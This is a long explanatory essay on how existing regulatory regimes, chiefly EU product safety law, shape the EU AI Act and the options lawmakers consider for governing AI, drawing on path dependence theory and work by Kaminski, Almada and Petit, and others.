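# How existing regulatory regimes shape and limit the options considered for governing AI

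## What existing regulatory regimes bring to AI rules

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation consists of the laws, technical standards and official guidance that govern how companies and public bodies build, sell and use AI systems. Very little of it was written from scratch. The people who write AI rules mostly work in institutions that already regulate something else, such as consumer products, personal data, banks, medical devices or the practice of law and medicine, and they bring the tools of those fields to AI. The European Union built its AI Act on product safety law. Britain relied more directly on its existing regulators. According to *New rules?* (2024), Smakman and Davies's comparison of regulatory regimes for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, the government asked those regulators in white papers to apply five broad principles to AI within their own remits,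 without giving them new statutory powers.

In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the American law professor Margot Kaminski uses "policy baggage" to mean the tools and known problems that a regulatory approach carries over from the fields where it developed. She examines risk regulation, which mainly tries to assess and reduce harms in advance rather than compensate people afterwards. Lawmakers who choose it usually assume that people will use the technology, so they try to fix its problems and seldom ask whether it should be used at all. They also deal better with harms they can quantify. A regulator can set a limit for a toxic chemical far more easily than it can tell a developer to make a hiring system fair. Injured people often get no compensation, and without their lawsuits regulators lose one way of learning what is going wrong. Kaminski based these conclusions on a comparison of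 AI laws and bills with older fields such as environmental law, so they are predictions from precedent, not measurements of how AI rules have performed.

There is still a reasonable case for borrowing from existing regimes. Kaminski herself grants in *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a short version of her argument on the legal site Lawfare, that AI harms tend to be systemic and large in scale, and that victims may struggle to prove what caused them. Those are good reasons to act before the harm instead of waiting for a court. Smakman and Davies have nearly the opposite complaint to hers. They think AI policy debates too often start from first principles and ignore what regulators of medicines, finance and carbon emissions have learned. They want something like the stress tests used for banks, and an ombudsman to hear complaints from individuals. The two complaints are compatible, because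 a legislator can copy the structure of an old statute without finding out how well it worked.

### Five questions to ask of any regime

A regulatory logic is the set of assumptions built into a regime about what it regulates and how. The answers to five questions reveal it: what is regulated, what triggers a duty, who bears that duty, what proves compliance, and what remedy follows when something goes wrong.

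Product safety is an unusually clear case because the EU has a common template for its product safety laws. Under this template, the New Legislative Framework adopted in 2008, manufacturers must show that goods meet essential requirements before sale. *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) contains the model clauses, with gaps for the details of each new law. The rules regulate products and apply when a product is placed on the market. The main duties fall on the manufacturer, who must design the product to the requirements, compile a technical file and complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that the product complies. The manufacturer then signs a declaration and affixes a mark. According to the EU's guidance page *Conformity assessment*, some manufacturers may do the checking themselves, while others must use a "notified body", an outside organisation that a member state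 has designated. A manufacturer who later has reason to think the product falls short must correct, withdraw or recall it. The manufacturer's clauses don't cover compensation for injured buyers, which falls under separate liability law.

Other regimes give quite different answers. The table simplifies, since details vary by country and by the riskiness of the activity.

| Regime | Regulated object | Trigger | Who bears the duty | Proof of compliance | Remedy |
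|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product safety | A product | Placing on the market | Manufacturer; lesser duties for importers and distributors | Technical file, conformity assessment, declaration, mark | Correction, withdrawal, recall |
| Data protection | Processing of personal data | Any processing, including collection and storage | The controller, who decides why and how to process the data | Records, risk assessments, evidence of safeguards | Orders to stop or erase, fines, compensation |
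| Bank supervision | The bank, including the models it relies on | Operating as a bank; for models, use in the business | The bank's board and managers | Model inventory, validation and monitoring records | Orders to fix faults, limits on business, penalties |
| Medical devices | A product with a medical purpose | An intended medical use, then sale | Manufacturer | Technical and clinical evidence, with outside review for riskier devices | Refusal of approval, correction, recall |
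| Licensed professions | The practice of a profession | Advising or treating a particular person | The individual practitioner | Training, examination, a current licence | Discipline, loss of licence, malpractice damages; action against the unlicensed |

A manufacturer's duties centre on the first sale, whereas a data controller's duties last for as long as it holds the data. Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, the controller must put suitable measures in place and be able to demonstrate that its processing complies. The focus on first sale already causes difficulty for some ordinary goods. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that the Commission's own evaluation found the product framework awkward for goods repaired or recycled after sale, since they may need a new check. The difficulty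 is greater for AI systems, because their behaviour can change with new data or an update.

The choice of regime can also take away a legal remedy. Kaminski cites *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 case in which the United States Supreme Court held that federal regulation of a medical device displaced an injured patient's claims under state law. The device had gone through the full federal approval process. A legislature that adopted device-style approval for AI, together with the same rule on state claims, would displace similar claims about AI, even if it did not intend to.

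### The EU AI Act in outline

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, describes it as the first comprehensive law on AI anywhere. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, meaning the probability of a harm combined with its severity. It bans some practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit, must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy before they go on the market. A third group, which includes chatbots, must disclose to people that they are dealing with AI. Spam filters, AI in video games and most other systems face no new rules. Most of the duties fall on the provider, who develops a system or has one developed and markets it under its own name. The deployer, who uses the system in the course of its work, has fewer. Separate rules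 cover general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks and have no single declared use. The first bans took effect in February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025 and most of the remainder in August 2026. An amending law of July 2026, the "AI Omnibus", postponed the high-risk requirements, which are the part of the Act closest to classic product law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) puts them at December 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

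### One conversation, five officials

Suppose a tenant writes to a general-purpose chatbot about three problems. A collector is demanding payment of a credit card debt from eight years ago, the tenant's chest has felt tight for three days, and the landlord is keeping the deposit under a lease clause that seems to allow it. The chatbot replies that the collector still has time to sue over the debt, that the tightness is probably stress, and that the clause is binding. All three answers are wrong, and the tenant relies on them. Five officials then receive the transcript.

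A product safety inspector looks at what the provider put on the market and for what purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider of a general assistant does not specify diagnosing patients or scoring debtors as a purpose. *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists customer service chatbots among the applications with few or no duties beyond transparency, and a general assistant is probably treated in much the same way. If a tenant who asks the assistant about a lease knows that a machine is answering, the inspector may have little left to check. Duties on the underlying model concern the model as a whole, and nobody has to check the advice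 about the lease.

The privacy regulator has more grounds to act, since the message is full of personal data, including health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. In May 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published its *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce*. The taskforce expected the public to type in personal data sooner or later. It added that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, could not escape responsibility by pointing to a ban on doing so, in a passage quoted in Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. It also found that OpenAI's steps to stop people misreading the chatbot's output did not satisfy the GDPR's accuracy principle, as Reuters reported in *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024). But that principle concerns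 data about people. A false statement about how long creditors have to sue describes nobody in particular, so the regulator has no obvious grounds to act on it.

The bank examiner will probably hand the transcript back because no bank was involved. If a bank had run the chatbot, the examiner would have asked about model risk management, which means inventorying, validating and monitoring models whose errors could cause loss. The examiner would still have started with the risk to the bank. The tenant's missed defence against the collector would matter if it led to complaints or legal claims against the bank, or involved a breach of a consumer protection rule that the examiner also enforces.

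A medical device reviewer considers an AI assistant's medical uses, not its answers about debts or leases. Software that assesses chest symptoms can count as a medical device, but that depends largely on what its maker intends and claims. If the provider sells a general assistant and tells users that it does not diagnose, the reviewer may have no device to review, even if many people ask the assistant about chest symptoms.

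Only the licensing boards start from the advice itself. In many places, applying the law to a particular tenant's lease requires a lawyer's licence, and much the same is true of applying medical knowledge to a patient's symptom. The boards know how to discipline a practitioner, but a chatbot's advice does not come from one. They could pursue the company for unlicensed practice, but then the quality of the answers would hardly matter, because even correct advice would be unlicensed. The boards also would not have to ask what the tenant would have done without the chatbot, which may well have been to consult nobody.

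So five officials could each do their jobs properly without any of them finding out whether the three answers were true. A court might still hear a negligence claim, and a consumer agency might object to the provider's advertising. Whether this gap is a fault is open to question. The stronger reason for concern is that a chatbot tailors its answer to one person's facts, which is what brings a human adviser under a licensing board. Wrong answers alone are a weaker reason, since library books and websites also give wrong answers about leases and no inspector reads them in advance.

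### The four stages of an option

Someone who wanted to close that gap could suggest many things: a duty of care for AI advice, perhaps, or a licence for the system itself. Most suggestions never come near a statute. The option set is the group of alternatives that decision-makers actually compare, and it is much smaller than the group that someone has proposed. An option can pass through four stages:

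1. Someone proposes it, in an article, a speech or a consultation response.
2. An official body puts it on a published list of possibilities.
3. Officials compare it in detail with the alternatives, usually on cost and effect.
4. A legislature or regulator enacts it.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) is an example of the first stage. It argues that legislatures and public agencies lack the technical knowledge to write good rules themselves, and proposes that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators. The paper shows that the idea existed by April 2023, but only a government's own documents can show whether it put the idea on its list of options.

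The EU's current review of product law shows how ideas in a single field can be at different stages. According to Ashton's June 2026 briefing, ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, wants to replace the system of harmonised standards with a permanent expert body inside the Commission. (A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, and the law presumes that a product which follows it complies.) ANEC's idea is at stage one. The idea of an EU-wide market surveillance authority had got further, because the Commission had named it as a possibility in its own strategy. A third idea, to let the Commission write technical specifications itself when the standards bodies fail to deliver, had reached a political deal and was close to enactment. It had been narrowed by then, so that the Commission may act without first asking the standards bodies only as a last resort, and the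 power lapses after 48 months.

The complaint that lawmakers "never considered" an option can mean that nobody had proposed it, that people had proposed it but no official list included it, or that officials listed it but dropped it without a detailed comparison. If officials compared an option with others and rejected it, they did consider it, even if they chose badly. Showing that nobody proposed an option requires searching a whole literature and finding nothing, whereas a published list can be enough to show that the option was missing from it. Neither finding explains why the option was left out. Path dependence, in which early choices make later departures from them harder or less likely, is one possible explanation, but lobbying or a lack of legal power could have the same result.

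Any such verdict also needs a date, because the rules can change. The AI Act of 2024 banned eight practices. The Omnibus of July 2026 added a ninth, AI tools that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from December 2026.

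## Path dependence and how to tell it from other explanations

Economists developed the idea of path dependence to explain why a technology can stay dominant long after the reasons for choosing it have gone. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David asked why typists still used a keyboard layout from the 1870s. David thought the layout had helped reduce jamming in early typewriters. Later machines didn't jam, but by then typists had trained on QWERTY. Offices therefore bought QWERTY machines, and the next typists trained on QWERTY too, whether or not anyone believed it was the best layout.

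W. Brian Arthur, another economist, supplied much of the mathematics, and the simplest version needs only an urn. Put in one red ball and one blue ball, one for each of two competing options. Draw a ball at random, return it, and add another of the same colour. Red has a 1/2 chance on the first draw. If red comes up, the urn holds two reds and a blue, and red's chance rises to 2/3. After another red it is 3/4. The probability that the first three draws are all red is therefore

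1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4,

which is twice the probability of three heads from a fair coin. The urn now holds four reds and one blue, so the fourth draw favours red by 4 to 1. Red got there by luck, since the balls differ only in colour.

If the drawing goes on indefinitely, the share of red balls settles at some value, and before the first draw every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After three reds, the chance that red ends up with more than half the balls is 15/16, but blue never disappears. For the leading option to drive out the other, its chance of being drawn must exceed its share of the balls, so an option with 60 per cent of the balls must get more than 60 per cent of the draws. Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) describes a market where one technology does take over, because each gets better as more people adopt it.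 When somebody calls a field of law "locked in", it helps to ask whether they mean that one option has a lasting lead or that it has driven out the others, since even a 4-to-1 lead for borrowed rules would leave room for new ones.

### From technologies to laws

Douglass North extended the argument to institutions in *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990). Institutions are expensive to set up, and people learn to work within them, gain from doing what others do, and plan on the rules lasting. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that political institutions are even harder to change than technologies. A bad statute, unlike a bad product, usually has no competitor that could replace it, and legislators often deliberately make statutes hard to repeal.

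Oona Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001) applied the idea to courts that follow precedent. Besides the increasing returns that the urn illustrates, Hathaway describes law that evolves in bursts, separated by long quiet periods in which past decisions narrow what can come next. The order in which courts hear cases can also matter by itself, because the first case sets the rule from which lawyers argue the next one. The urn can't reproduce that effect, because drawing two reds and then a blue leaves the same balls in it as drawing a blue and then two reds. The social scientist Scott Page discussed this limitation in *Path Dependence* (2006).

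Several things make a regulatory approach more likely to be used again once it has been adopted. An agency that hires people to read technical files will have those skills available when the next problem arrives, and perhaps few others. Each court ruling on a phrase makes that phrase safer to reuse than a new one. Consultants and auditors sell compliance with the existing rules, and their clients build departments around it. Kaminski observes that the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, has made impact assessments routine in many organisations.

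Standards bodies also add to the stock. In June 2026 CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations, approved a standard on quality management, the first European standard written to support the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that experts from ANEC, the consumer body that wants to replace the harmonised standards system, contributed from the beginning. ANEC presumably took part because the work would go ahead with or without it. That is a sensible reason to take part, but it also leads critics of a regime to add to it.

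A law can also remove alternatives to itself. An EU regulation often stops member states from writing their own rules on the same matter. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, suggests that the AI Act's main effect is probably to displace national autonomy in this way. If so, Europe will have fewer national experiments to learn from.

### Liebowitz and Margolis's objection

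None of this shows that any particular rule is bad. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, argued that nobody had ever shown the Dvorak keyboard layout to be much better than QWERTY. The best-known trial in Dvorak's favour, by the US Navy during the Second World War, had serious flaws, and August Dvorak himself seems to have been involved in it. A more careful test for the US government in 1956 found no good reason to retrain typists.

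Their *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) then sorted path dependence into three degrees:

- **First degree.** An early choice fixes what follows, and no harm comes of it. Countries had to pick a side of the road to drive on, and either would have done.
- **Second degree.** The choice turns out badly and is expensive to reverse, but the people who made it could not have known.
- **Third degree.** A better option was known and achievable at the time, and people still ended up with the worse one.

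Only the last is an avoidable error. Many critics of AI rules don't make this distinction. They show that a rule came from somewhere else and works poorly, then conclude that someone made an avoidable error.

The AI Act's treatment of general-purpose models is hard to classify. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, points out that the Commission's 2021 proposal did not define general-purpose AI and addressed only systems designed for specific purposes. Negotiators were still arguing over the most capable models in the last weeks of talks. The omission looks like a second-degree case because ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022, but OpenAI had released GPT-3, an earlier large language model, in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. A drafter who followed the field closely could have anticipated the problem. Calling the omission avoidable would also require showing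 that someone had a workable rule to offer in early 2021.

A fair objection to the scheme is that the third degree may be nearly empty by definition, because if people know of a better option and can easily reach it, somebody will usually have taken it already. Pierson answered that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on markets to weed out errors, and that politics has much weaker means of doing so. A person whom a bad rule fails to protect can't take their business elsewhere.

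### Silence, imitation and gradual change

Political scientists have another explanation for missing options, one that doesn't depend on history. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that powerful groups sometimes get their way by keeping an issue from being raised. An issue or alternative that never reaches the point where anyone must decide on it is a non-decision. Non-decisions are hard to observe because they leave no event to study. Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) tried to detect one by comparing two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed an air pollution ordinance in 1949, while Gary, where a single company dominated the economy, waited until 1962. Crenson concluded that the company's reputation had delayed the issue in Gary, although the company had done little openly to oppose it. A non-decision of this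 kind requires someone who benefits from the issue not being raised, whereas path dependence can occur without such a person, because officials may leave an option out merely because none of their forms or procedures has a place for it.

Organisations also copy each other. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organisations in the same field grow alike: they are pressured by others they depend on, they imitate apparently successful peers when unsure what to do, and they hire people with the same professional training. Copying differs from path dependence in where the model comes from. A government that extends its own data protection law to AI is following its own past, while one that adopts a foreign data protection law because its neighbours have done so is copying. Kaminski mentions numerous regimes that now copy the GDPR's tools, and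 most of these are examples of copying rather than path dependence, at least until they have their own staff and case law.

In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen objected to the assumption that institutions stay the same until a crisis breaks them, and described ways in which they change gradually. In layering, legislators add new rules and leave the old ones in place. In conversion, they turn an existing institution to a new purpose, so familiar wording can hide quite a large change in what a rule is for. The AI Act has some of both. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, describe a law that began as a transplant of the EU's product safety template and later acquired its provisions on general-purpose models, which is layering. The Act also converted the template itself. Products have carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's sign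 of conformity, for decades, but Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, note that nobody had used it to attest compliance with fundamental rights before the Act.

### Kaminski on transplanted risk regulation

Some steps in Kaminski's argument about policy baggage are better supported than others. She first observes that regulators choose to describe AI's harms as risks, to use the tools of risk regulation, and to adopt a particular model of it. They could have chosen differently each time, since the law has other ways of dealing with danger, from outright bans to class actions.

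She then argues that the tools are transplants. Legal scholars already used that word for rules that one country takes from another, and Vanessa Casado Pérez and Yael Lifshitz extended it to rules that move between subjects within one legal system. Kaminski finds at least four models from which AI risk regulation descends:

- **Quantitative risk assessment** grew up in American agencies between the 1960s and the 1980s. Officials measure a harm before they regulate it and usually weigh costs against benefits.
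- **Democratic oversight** comes from the US National Environmental Policy Act, which makes agencies publish an environmental impact statement before a project begins, so that the public can argue about it.
- **Allocation of enforcement by risk** spread from Britain after the Hampton Report of 2005. Regulators score firms or activities as high, medium or low risk and send their inspectors accordingly.
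- **Enterprise risk management** is what companies do internally to avoid losses and penalties. Governments can encourage it with guidance or the threat of enforcement.

The draft AI Act derived from both the British model and product law. NIST, the American standards agency, built its risk management framework on its earlier cybersecurity work, which drew on enterprise risk management. A Washington State bill that would have opened assessments of government systems to public comment drew on environmental law.

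A tool's origins matter because one name can cover different tools. A system impact assessment may be a public document meant to start a debate, a substitute for a licence, open to inspection by a regulator, or an internal memo. These purposes conflict, because a company may search less thoroughly for its own faults if it knows it must publish them, and a public consultation is too slow and costly to repeat with every software update. Kaminski thinks many disputes over AI rules arise because lawmakers build one version while campaigners ask for another.

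The last step is the baggage itself: an assumption that the technology will be adopted, a preference for what officials can count, and little compensation. In one of her examples from older fields, American regulators had to work out what animal studies of carcinogens implied for people. They settled on a factor of one hundred, which looks scientific but was largely a judgement about how cautious to be. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to a study she cites, declined to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify the risk. With AI, a standard-setter who chooses a numerical measure of fairness makes the same kind of hidden policy choice.

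Kaminski has good evidence that AI rules descend from risk regulation, but less evidence that this origin constrains lawmakers. She compared five instruments, chosen for their potential influence and variety, and two of them were bills that had not passed. Risk regulation also includes much stricter tools than the AI rules adopted. In 1958 Congress in effect barred food additives that research linked to cancer, and the United States still licenses medicines and nuclear reactors before use. None of her five instruments contained a true licensing scheme. The influence of risk regulation in general can't explain this absence, because risk regulation includes licensing. Lawmakers could have chosen lighter tools because of the particular model they started from, as she suggests, or because of industry pressure or a dislike of strict rules. She presents path dependence as a future danger, to consider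 "before we end up trapped", and doesn't ask lawmakers to abandon risk regulation.

### Almada and Petit on the AI Act

Almada and Petit's *The EU AI Act* (2025) makes a narrower argument about a single statute. The Act combines two traditions of EU law, product safety and the protection of fundamental rights. These traditions have different structures, and a law that combines them without allowing for the differences can fail. Almada and Petit trace the resulting difficulties through three themes: the pacing problem, in which technology moves faster than law; the "regulatory lens"; and institutional path dependence. Their 2022 working paper on the draft Act, also called *The EU AI Act*, had a mismatch between means and ends in place of the "regulatory lens".

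According to *The EU AI Act* on the IACL-AIDC Blog, product rules state in advance what a maker must do, whereas the content of a right emerges afterwards, through cases argued in their social context. Kaminski and Selbst add that a product regime relies on recalls, and so tolerates some harm before anyone acts, while the question in EU fundamental rights law is normally whether a violation has occurred. A rejected job applicant wants to know whether the employer discriminated, but a market inspector is better placed to find out whether the software's maker kept proper test records. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) finds the same emphasis in the Act's text, where the strictest obligations are the ones an auditor can check.

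Path dependence plausibly works through institutions, since a law that uses countries' existing market surveillance authorities and standards bodies will tend to adopt their habits too. But the early national plans that Kaminski and Selbst collected were rather mixed. Finland proposed to use ten existing market surveillance authorities, Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, Luxembourg and Malta turned to data protection authorities, and Poland and Romania planned new bodies. If inherited institutions had determined these choices, more plans should have resembled Finland's.

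The history of the Act's text also provides mixed evidence for path dependence. Kaminski and Selbst trace almost all of the Act's original bans to news stories about particular uses of AI, and several of its rights provisions to criticism from data protection regulators and others. Outside pressure could evidently change the text, but it mostly added provisions and left the product safety core in place. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance*, stress that the Act contains provisions for regulatory learning so that it can keep up with the technology. Those provisions weaken any claim of complete lock-in, although regulators who learn mainly from product files may improve only at reviewing those files.

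Almada and Petit's working paper, last revised in October 2023, proposed adjustments to the text. Their 2025 article instead leaves the problems to implementation and future legislation, because by then the text was law.

### The case for borrowing

The simplest defence of an old regulatory tool is that it may suit the new problem. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommend management-based regulation, which requires firms to set up systems to find and control their own risks. Regulators already use it in other fields. Coglianese and Crum think AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules. A ban on racial variables, for instance, would not stop a model from discriminating through postal codes that correlate with race. They still accept ordinary product tests for narrow tasks, so a car's AI-assisted brakes can reasonably face the same test as any other brakes.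 This is a useful way to judge borrowed tools because it considers the task instead of treating AI as one thing.

Borrowing also brings in people who are ready to start work. A new agency has to find a building, a budget and specialists, and technology companies can easily outbid it for the specialists. An existing regulator already has inspectors, forms and powers that courts have examined. Companies also get some legal certainty, since they can guess how an inspector will read a familiar phrase. Kaminski and Selbst expect AI providers to want certainty above all, and therefore think the technical standards will probably become the law in practice.

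Legitimacy is perhaps the most underrated of these advantages. Some European countries have had data protection laws since the 1970s, and an EU directive followed in the 1990s, so the GDPR already had institutions and public support when it was adopted in 2016. The AI Act took three years to draft and had no earlier directive to build on. Kaminski and Selbst, who are critical of the product safety approach, think the Act may face legitimacy problems for that reason. Their comparison supports more continuity with existing regimes, provided the right regime is chosen.

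They also concede that the Act's reliance on product safety makes more sense alongside other EU law. A person whose data a company misuses can still complain under the GDPR, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still applies. The Act's lack of many individual remedies matters less if other laws provide them. This defence is weaker for harms that involve no personal data, such as the chatbot's false statement about an old debt.

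Calling conformity assessment "tested" also needs some care. Its decades of use on toasters and toys show that it can deal with electric shocks and small parts, but provide very little evidence about whether it can deal with discrimination.

### Three tests and four rivals

Reused text is the easiest evidence of path dependence to find, but it is also the weakest. When a new AI law repeats the definitions and procedures of an older one, its drafters clearly drew on the older law, though they may have kept the wording because it was good. The evidence is stronger when the reused wording fits badly, for example when a duty that depends on a product's declared use is applied to a model that has no declared use.

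A better test is to look for an option that was publicly debated before the official list was drawn up but is missing from it. The Ada Lovelace Institute raised the possibility of a solution that avoided European standards altogether while the AI Act was before the European Parliament. The Commission had already published its list of options with its 2021 proposal, so the omission does not count against that list. Andrew Tutt's 2017 article *An FDA for Algorithms* proposed a licensing agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, so any later list could have included that option.

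The most informative evidence is a stated reason for leaving the option out. An official who writes that the burden of licensing would outweigh the harm it prevents has judged licensing on its merits. An official who writes that licensing is incompatible with the existing framework, or that the current authorities have no procedure for it, has ruled it out because of the existing regime.

Four other explanations can produce some of the same evidence. The table gives what each would lead one to expect.

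| Explanation | Reused text | Debated options missing from the list | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path dependence | Common, even where it fits badly | Those for which the old regime has no tools | Incompatible with existing rules or bodies |
| Lobbying | Where it suits organised interests | Those that would cost these interests most | Often cost or competitiveness, in terms close to the lobbyists' submissions |
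| Limits on legal powers | Where it secures a legal basis | Those beyond the institution's powers | A treaty, constitution or statute |
| Political ideology | No clear pattern | Those the governing side dislikes; the list changes after elections | A principle, such as small government or precaution |
| Good fit | Where it works | Those that perform worse | A comparison on the merits |

In Europe, limits on the EU's legal powers are a serious rival explanation to path dependence. Kaminski and Selbst explain that the EU may act only where its treaties give it power, and that the AI Act rests largely on the power to regulate the internal market. That power easily covers a law about products that cross borders, but it might not cover a general statute on how public bodies may use AI. The Commission could therefore have had a legal reason to choose the product form even if it had no product inspectors.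 But they also report that the EU has come to treat many different matters as internal market questions, which makes limited powers a less convincing explanation on their own.

Lobbying is harder to separate from path dependence, because companies that have already paid to comply with an old regime have a reason to lobby for its extension. In that case, lobbying is part of how path dependence works. Researchers can tell the two explanations apart when the companies pressing for the old model have no investment in it, or when officials keep the old model although the main lobbies want something else.

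Stated reasons can mislead as well. An official who has yielded to industry pressure, or who dislikes an option, may find it easier to write that the option is incompatible with existing law. This claim is more credible if internal drafts or consultation replies support it, and less credible if another institution accommodated the option under the same legal framework.

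## Product safety law and the EU AI Act

Since 1985, the European Union has regulated many goods using a method that the New Legislative Framework streamlined in 2008. The AI Act extends this method to software that ranks job applicants or assesses welfare claims, where the main danger is unfair treatment rather than physical injury.

### How a product reaches the market

EU toy law sets essential requirements for products such as children's trampolines. These requirements describe a result, such as keeping children safe in normal use, without specifying dimensions or materials. A 2008 EU Decision makes this approach the general rule for product laws. Under the Decision, the requirements should also be clear enough for someone to assess compliance even where no standard exists. This condition has been difficult to meet in the AI Act.

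The Commission then asks a European standards body for a harmonised standard that turns the results into things an engineer can measure. The standard for trampolines is EN 71-14. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) mention others for children's chemistry sets and "olfactory board games". Once the standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a trampoline built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may ignore the standard, but must then prove compliance another way.

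The next step is conformity assessment. The Decision gives legislators a menu of procedures, from least to most stringent, to choose from in proportion to the risk. Under the lightest procedure the manufacturer carries out the whole assessment, while under heavier ones a notified body examines the design, the production process or both. The manufacturer then signs the declaration, affixes the CE mark and can sell the product in every member state. After that, national market surveillance authorities can demand documents or order a recall. Usually no public official examines the product before it goes on sale, whereas a public authority such as the European Medicines Agency assesses each medicine before sale.

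### A hiring tool under the Act

Suppose a company in Lisbon builds software that reads CVs and ranks the people who sent them, and an employer in Ghent wants to buy it. Employment is one of eight areas in the Act's annex of high-risk uses. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company, as provider, will have to do the following before the first sale:

1. Set up a process for finding and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and keep it going for as long as the tool is in use.
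2. Check that the training and test data are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible.
3. Write the technical documentation, build in automatic logs, and design the tool so that a person can oversee it and override its rankings.
4. Run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for how the company designs, tests and monitors its tools.
5. Assess its own compliance, with no notified body involved.
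6. Sign the declaration, add the CE mark and register the tool in a public EU database, along with its instructions for use.

The company must show the technical documentation to the authorities if they ask, but not to applicants.

The employer has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, monitor the tool and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. A public employer must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, a leaked draft of the Act dated January 2021 would have protected overseers from any negative consequences for disregarding the tool's output. The published proposal dropped that protection, let the employer organise oversight as it saw fit, and mentioned competence and authority only in the preamble. The final Act moved competence and authority into the binding text but did not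 restore the protection.

If the tool turns out not to comply, the company must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A national market surveillance authority supervises the tool if the company built it on another firm's language model. If the company also developed the underlying general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office supervises the tool under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

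### Wording from 2008

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius trace much of the 2021 draft's wording to the 2008 Decision. The final Act cites the Decision as part of the New Legislative Framework, in a passage included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The table compares some of the provisions. The AI Act's definition in the first row follows Springlex (2024), an online copy of the Act.

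| Subject | 2008 Decision | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Placing on the market | "the first making available of a product" | "the first making available of an AI system" or general-purpose model |
| Main duty-holder | Manufacturer, who makes a product or has it made and markets it under its own name | Provider, who develops a system or has it developed and markets it, or puts it into service, under its own name |
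| Effect of standards | Products that follow listed standards enjoy a presumption of conformity | High-risk systems that follow listed standards enjoy the same presumption |
| Declaration | Manufacturer takes responsibility by drawing it up | Provider takes responsibility by drawing it up |
| Faults found later | Correct, withdraw or recall | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall |
| CE mark | Visible, legible and indelible, or on packaging and documents | The same, with a digital mark for systems supplied digitally |

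The drafters adapted the product safety template to AI. The Act accounts for a provider's ability to disable software remotely, which the maker of a simple physical product lacks, and it covers companies that build a system only for their own use. Some of the leftover wording fits software poorly but does no harm, such as the requirement for an indelible mark on a program that changes every month. Reused wording is weak evidence of path dependence, so the drafters' reasons for choosing the template matter more.

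### Why the drafters chose it

Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting in the Commission's digital department, presented the proposed AI Act at a research workshop in May 2021. The lawyers Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius repeat two of his examples of banned manipulation. In one, an inaudible sound in a lorry cab pushes the driver to work longer than is safe. In the other, a talking doll leads a child into dangerous games. They found the examples close to fantastical. Both examples involve a physical object and a risk of injury, the kind of harm a product safety lawyer might imagine, but two examples can't establish why the Commission chose a product safety framework.

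The 2008 Decision better explains why the Commission used the product safety template for AI. It acknowledges that no law can force future legislators to use the template, but records "a clear political commitment" by the Parliament and the Council to respect it, and asks them to justify any departure. A Commission official drafting rules for the sale of AI systems therefore had a default and needed a reason to abandon it. The reason the Decision stresses most is that a comprehensive legal system already exists, as it did for medicines and tobacco. AI was too new to have one, so although its novelty might seem a good argument for new kinds of rules, it left the official without the easiest justification for departing from the template.

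The EU also had a practical reason to regulate AI through its product safety framework, which already governed many of the machines, lifts, toys and medical devices that contain AI systems. If the software had been regulated by a different method, a lift manufacturer would have had to follow two unrelated procedures for the same lift.

The Act's legal basis also explains part of its design. Most of the Act rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the internal market power, which explains why it regulates placing systems on the market. But the Commission could have used the same power to write a different kind of market law, without harmonised standards or self-assessment. The EU's Tobacco Products Directive also rests on Article 114, and tobacco is among the fields where the 2008 Decision accepts "other regulatory solutions".

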